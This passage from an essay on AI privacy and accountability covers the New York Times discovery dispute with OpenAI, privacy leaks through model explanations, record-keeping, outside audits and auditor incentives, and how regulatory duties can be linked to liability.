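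The next dispute was over whether OpenAI had protected privacy too much. Its AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions in the chats, or over a thousand for each chat that contained any. Wang called the volume "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work and redact less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted books and articles. OpenAI must remove identifying details from these too.

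In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI told the court for two years that it could not search its chats for their articles, although it already had tools to do so, and that it deleted billions of conversations (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practice in a hard-fought case, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

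If the allegation about searching is true, OpenAI's secrecy about its own tools made the case more intrusive for its users. An early search that an independent expert could check might have answered much of the question with fewer chats. It would still have needed a large number, because the rarer a fault is, the more people's conversations an investigator has to search to measure it. In September, OpenAI reported that it had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million chats (PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026)). That is about one in 830,000, so a sample of 100,000 chats would probably have contained none.

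The publishers want the court to forbid OpenAI from relying on the sample, which would remove the figure of 24 from the case. Both sides have asked for a ruling without a full trial and were still waiting for one on 2 November (Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The request for sanctions also seems undecided.

### When an explanation reveals training data

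Explanations can reduce privacy on a smaller scale. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, might explain which facts counted most against the applicant. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick tested what an attacker could learn from explanations like this.

Some common methods explain a model's decision about an applicant by measuring how much the output would change if each fact about the applicant changed slightly. A model tends to be more confident about records it trained on, so small changes to those records barely affect its output. An attacker who already has someone's details can submit them and ask for an explanation. If the explanation shows that small changes would have little effect, this suggests that the person was in the training data, which would be damaging if the model was trained on people who had defaulted on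 loans.

The researchers found that such explanations could leak a significant amount about individual records. Methods that only test how the model responds to altered inputs leaked less, but their explanations can be less faithful to the model. An earlier version of the work also studied explanations that show the past cases which most influenced a decision. These cases are real people's records, and the researchers recovered large parts of the training data by repeatedly requesting explanations. People from minorities and people with unusual records were more exposed.

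An explanation can also tell a customer what would have changed the result, as the EU Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2023) showed that such an explanation can also reveal whether a person's record was in the model's training data. The record is more likely to have been there if it would take a large change to reverse the decision.

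These are good reasons to choose explanations carefully but poor reasons to refuse them. The attacks work best against models that fit their training data too closely, and the attacker usually needs the person's full record and many answers from the model. A bank can give each customer one explanation of the decision on her own application, in approximate terms. Offering unlimited explanations to anyone through a website would be much riskier.

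### Products that protect users and hide the evidence

ChatGPT offers temporary chats for conversations that users do not want kept. The publishers count these chats, and others that users deleted, as lost evidence. Deletion protects a user who asks about her illness, but it also removes any trace of an article that ChatGPT copied for her. According to the News Plaintiffs, more than a million of the 20 million chats first chosen for the sample were gone by the time OpenAI went to produce them, so it had to substitute others.

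The messaging app Signal has taken this approach much further. When an American grand jury demanded information about an account in 2016, Signal could supply only the dates the user had signed up and last connected. Signal's users value the app for keeping so little data, but an AI product that did the same would give a regulator almost nothing to examine.

Suppose the clinic's AI tool deletes every message once the doctor has replied. The tool then puts a patient's diagnosis into a reply meant for her sister. The patient complains, the supplier denies it, and neither has a record. If the tool runs in sealed hardware, even the supplier's engineers may be unable to see how often it makes this mistake.

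The supplier can avoid part of this conflict by recording movements of data instead of their content. Its log might show that the tool opened one patient's file while drafting a reply to somebody else, without storing a word of either message. It might also show that 40,000 messages went into a training set on 3 March, and under which contract. The patient could keep the full text on her own phone and show it to an investigator if she chose. But the Times could not have used such a log to find out whether ChatGPT had copied an article, because that depends on the words. Even without the messages, a list of who wrote to a psychiatric clinic and when is sensitive.

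### How outsiders can check without seeing everything

One remedy is to publish a server's software and let users' devices verify that the server is running it. Apple publishes the compiled server software for Private Cloud Compute, the sealed service that handles some of its AI requests, and an iPhone sends those requests only to a server that can prove cryptographically that it is running a published version. Researchers can then look for flaws in the software without seeing anyone's requests.

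As with Google's public log, someone competent still has to read the published program, because a server could run exactly that code and infer users' illnesses if the code was written to do so. The proof also does not cover data that leave the sealed part of the system. It is much better suited to supporting claims such as "we do not store your request" than claims that a use is fair.

Another option is to let an authority or an opponent's experts inspect the data in confidence. In the copyright case, OpenAI let the publishers inspect its training data on OpenAI's laptops in a single room in San Francisco, under tight restrictions. The News Plaintiffs complain of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and say that OpenAI's engineers later erased their programs and search results. OpenAI replies that the publishers had asked for the change that caused the loss, that no actual data disappeared,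 and that they only had to run their searches again. Whoever was right, a regulator that uses a company's machines, tools and engineers depends on the company it is checking. It would do better to bring its own software and keep its own copy of the results.

Independent auditors could also check the system, so that the public learns the result without seeing the data. Mökander divides AI audits into those that test what a system does and those that assess how the company manages it. In the first kind, an auditor might try to extract patients' messages from the clinic supplier's model. In the second, an auditor would ask who approved the training and whether anyone could have stopped it. Protecting privacy requires both, because a well-run company can still have a model that leaks data, and a model that passes every test may contain data the company had no right to use.

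Safety auditors in other industries often struggle to get evidence, and Mökander expects AI auditors to have the same problem because intellectual property and privacy law restrict what they may see. A company could therefore cite its users' privacy as a reason to stop anyone from checking how it treats them. Mökander also cites the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to produce comfort.

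Some audits do not need the company's help. In an American experiment that Mökander describes, researchers answered job advertisements with similar invented CVs and varied only the names. CVs with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. Researchers could test a hiring tool for the depression inference in a similar way, by having actors give identical answers in different voices. This method can find a hidden inference that affects decisions, but it cannot show how long the company keeps the recordings.

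How well audits work seems to depend on who chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with several hundred of these plants. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

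Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI privacy, and privacy auditors have no instrument as simple as an emissions meter. But an auditor hired by an AI company has the same incentive if it hopes for more work from that company. A regulator could copy the Gujarat rules fairly cheaply by keeping a list of qualified auditors and charging companies a standard fee.

A duty to commission audits may also achieve little if companies can decide whether it applies to them. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit for bias. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues, reports that students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tools, or decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The researchers could not tell which, so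 opacity also limited their check on compliance.

### Duties before the harm, liability after it

Legislators who want to strengthen design, transparency or accountability can impose duties on companies before anything goes wrong, such as deleting messages that are no longer needed, or make them pay for harm afterwards.

Duties that apply before harm occurs leave records that a regulator can check. Cofone supports them for uses such as automated hiring, where some groups' opportunities may slowly narrow in a way that no single applicant could prove. Liability can address harms that those rules miss, if someone notices them and can prove who caused them.

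Cofone joins the two by letting a breach of an early duty trigger liability later. He has in mind harms that regulators could not have anticipated but that a court can verify afterwards. In the clinic's case, it might work like this:

1. The law requires the supplier to keep patients' messages only as long as it needs them to draft replies.
2. The supplier keeps them for three years and trains a model on them.
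3. An insurer buys the model and finds that it can predict which customers will develop an expensive illness. Nobody had foreseen this use.
4. A patient whose premium has risen sues the supplier.
5. She shows that it kept her messages too long, that the model learned from them and that the prediction harmed her. She does not have to show that the supplier should have foreseen what the insurer would do.

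The link helps with opacity because a judge can check how long a company kept messages much more easily than she can interpret a model. It also strengthens the design duty, since a product manager who ignores that duty now risks claims from patients as well as a fine.

The earlier example of the company that stands to gain €50 million shows how the two could work together, assuming that 40% of penalties survive appeal.

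| | €200 million fine only | Fine plus €250 million in damages |
|---|---|---|
| No useful records, 10% chance of being caught | €8 million | €18 million |
| Compulsory records, 30% chance of being caught | €24 million | €54 million |

Neither compulsory records nor extra liability deters the company on its own, but together they do. Other figures would give different results, and a high enough penalty would deter the company whether or not it kept records. The example shows only that one reform can look useless when a legislator tries it without the other.

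Cofone's link has several problems. The patient still has to prove that the model learned something from her messages, and membership tests rarely detect a single document. A court could make this easier by presuming that it did if the supplier cannot produce the records it was supposed to keep, which would also give suppliers a reason to keep them. The breach may also have little to do with the harm. If the supplier kept postal addresses too long but the insurer's prediction came from messages it was entitled to keep, the link would not help her. And someone like the rejected job applicant, whose own data were never in the training set, could not complain that the developer had kept them too long.

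A more serious danger is that if breaching a design duty makes a company liable, its lawyers will argue that fulfilling the duty should protect it. American employers won a similar argument about complaints procedures, and the result was symbolic compliance. Cofone's wider proposal guards against this, because courts would treat a breach as only one way to establish liability and would not accept compliance as a defence. A legislature that made companies liable for breaches without adopting these safeguards could leave patients worse off than before.

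Which reform should come first depends on what is holding the others back. Where a regulator imposes large fines but cannot collect them, as in Ireland, the obvious first step is to require companies that appeal to guarantee payment. When a company has trained on private messages and nobody can tell, a larger fine would do little, and regulators need records of where training data came from and staff who can inspect them. These records are easier to demand before training than to reconstruct afterwards. But if a company can do without the data altogether, as with other people's emails in a user's inbox, a ban on taking the emails protects those people more directly than a record of what was taken.
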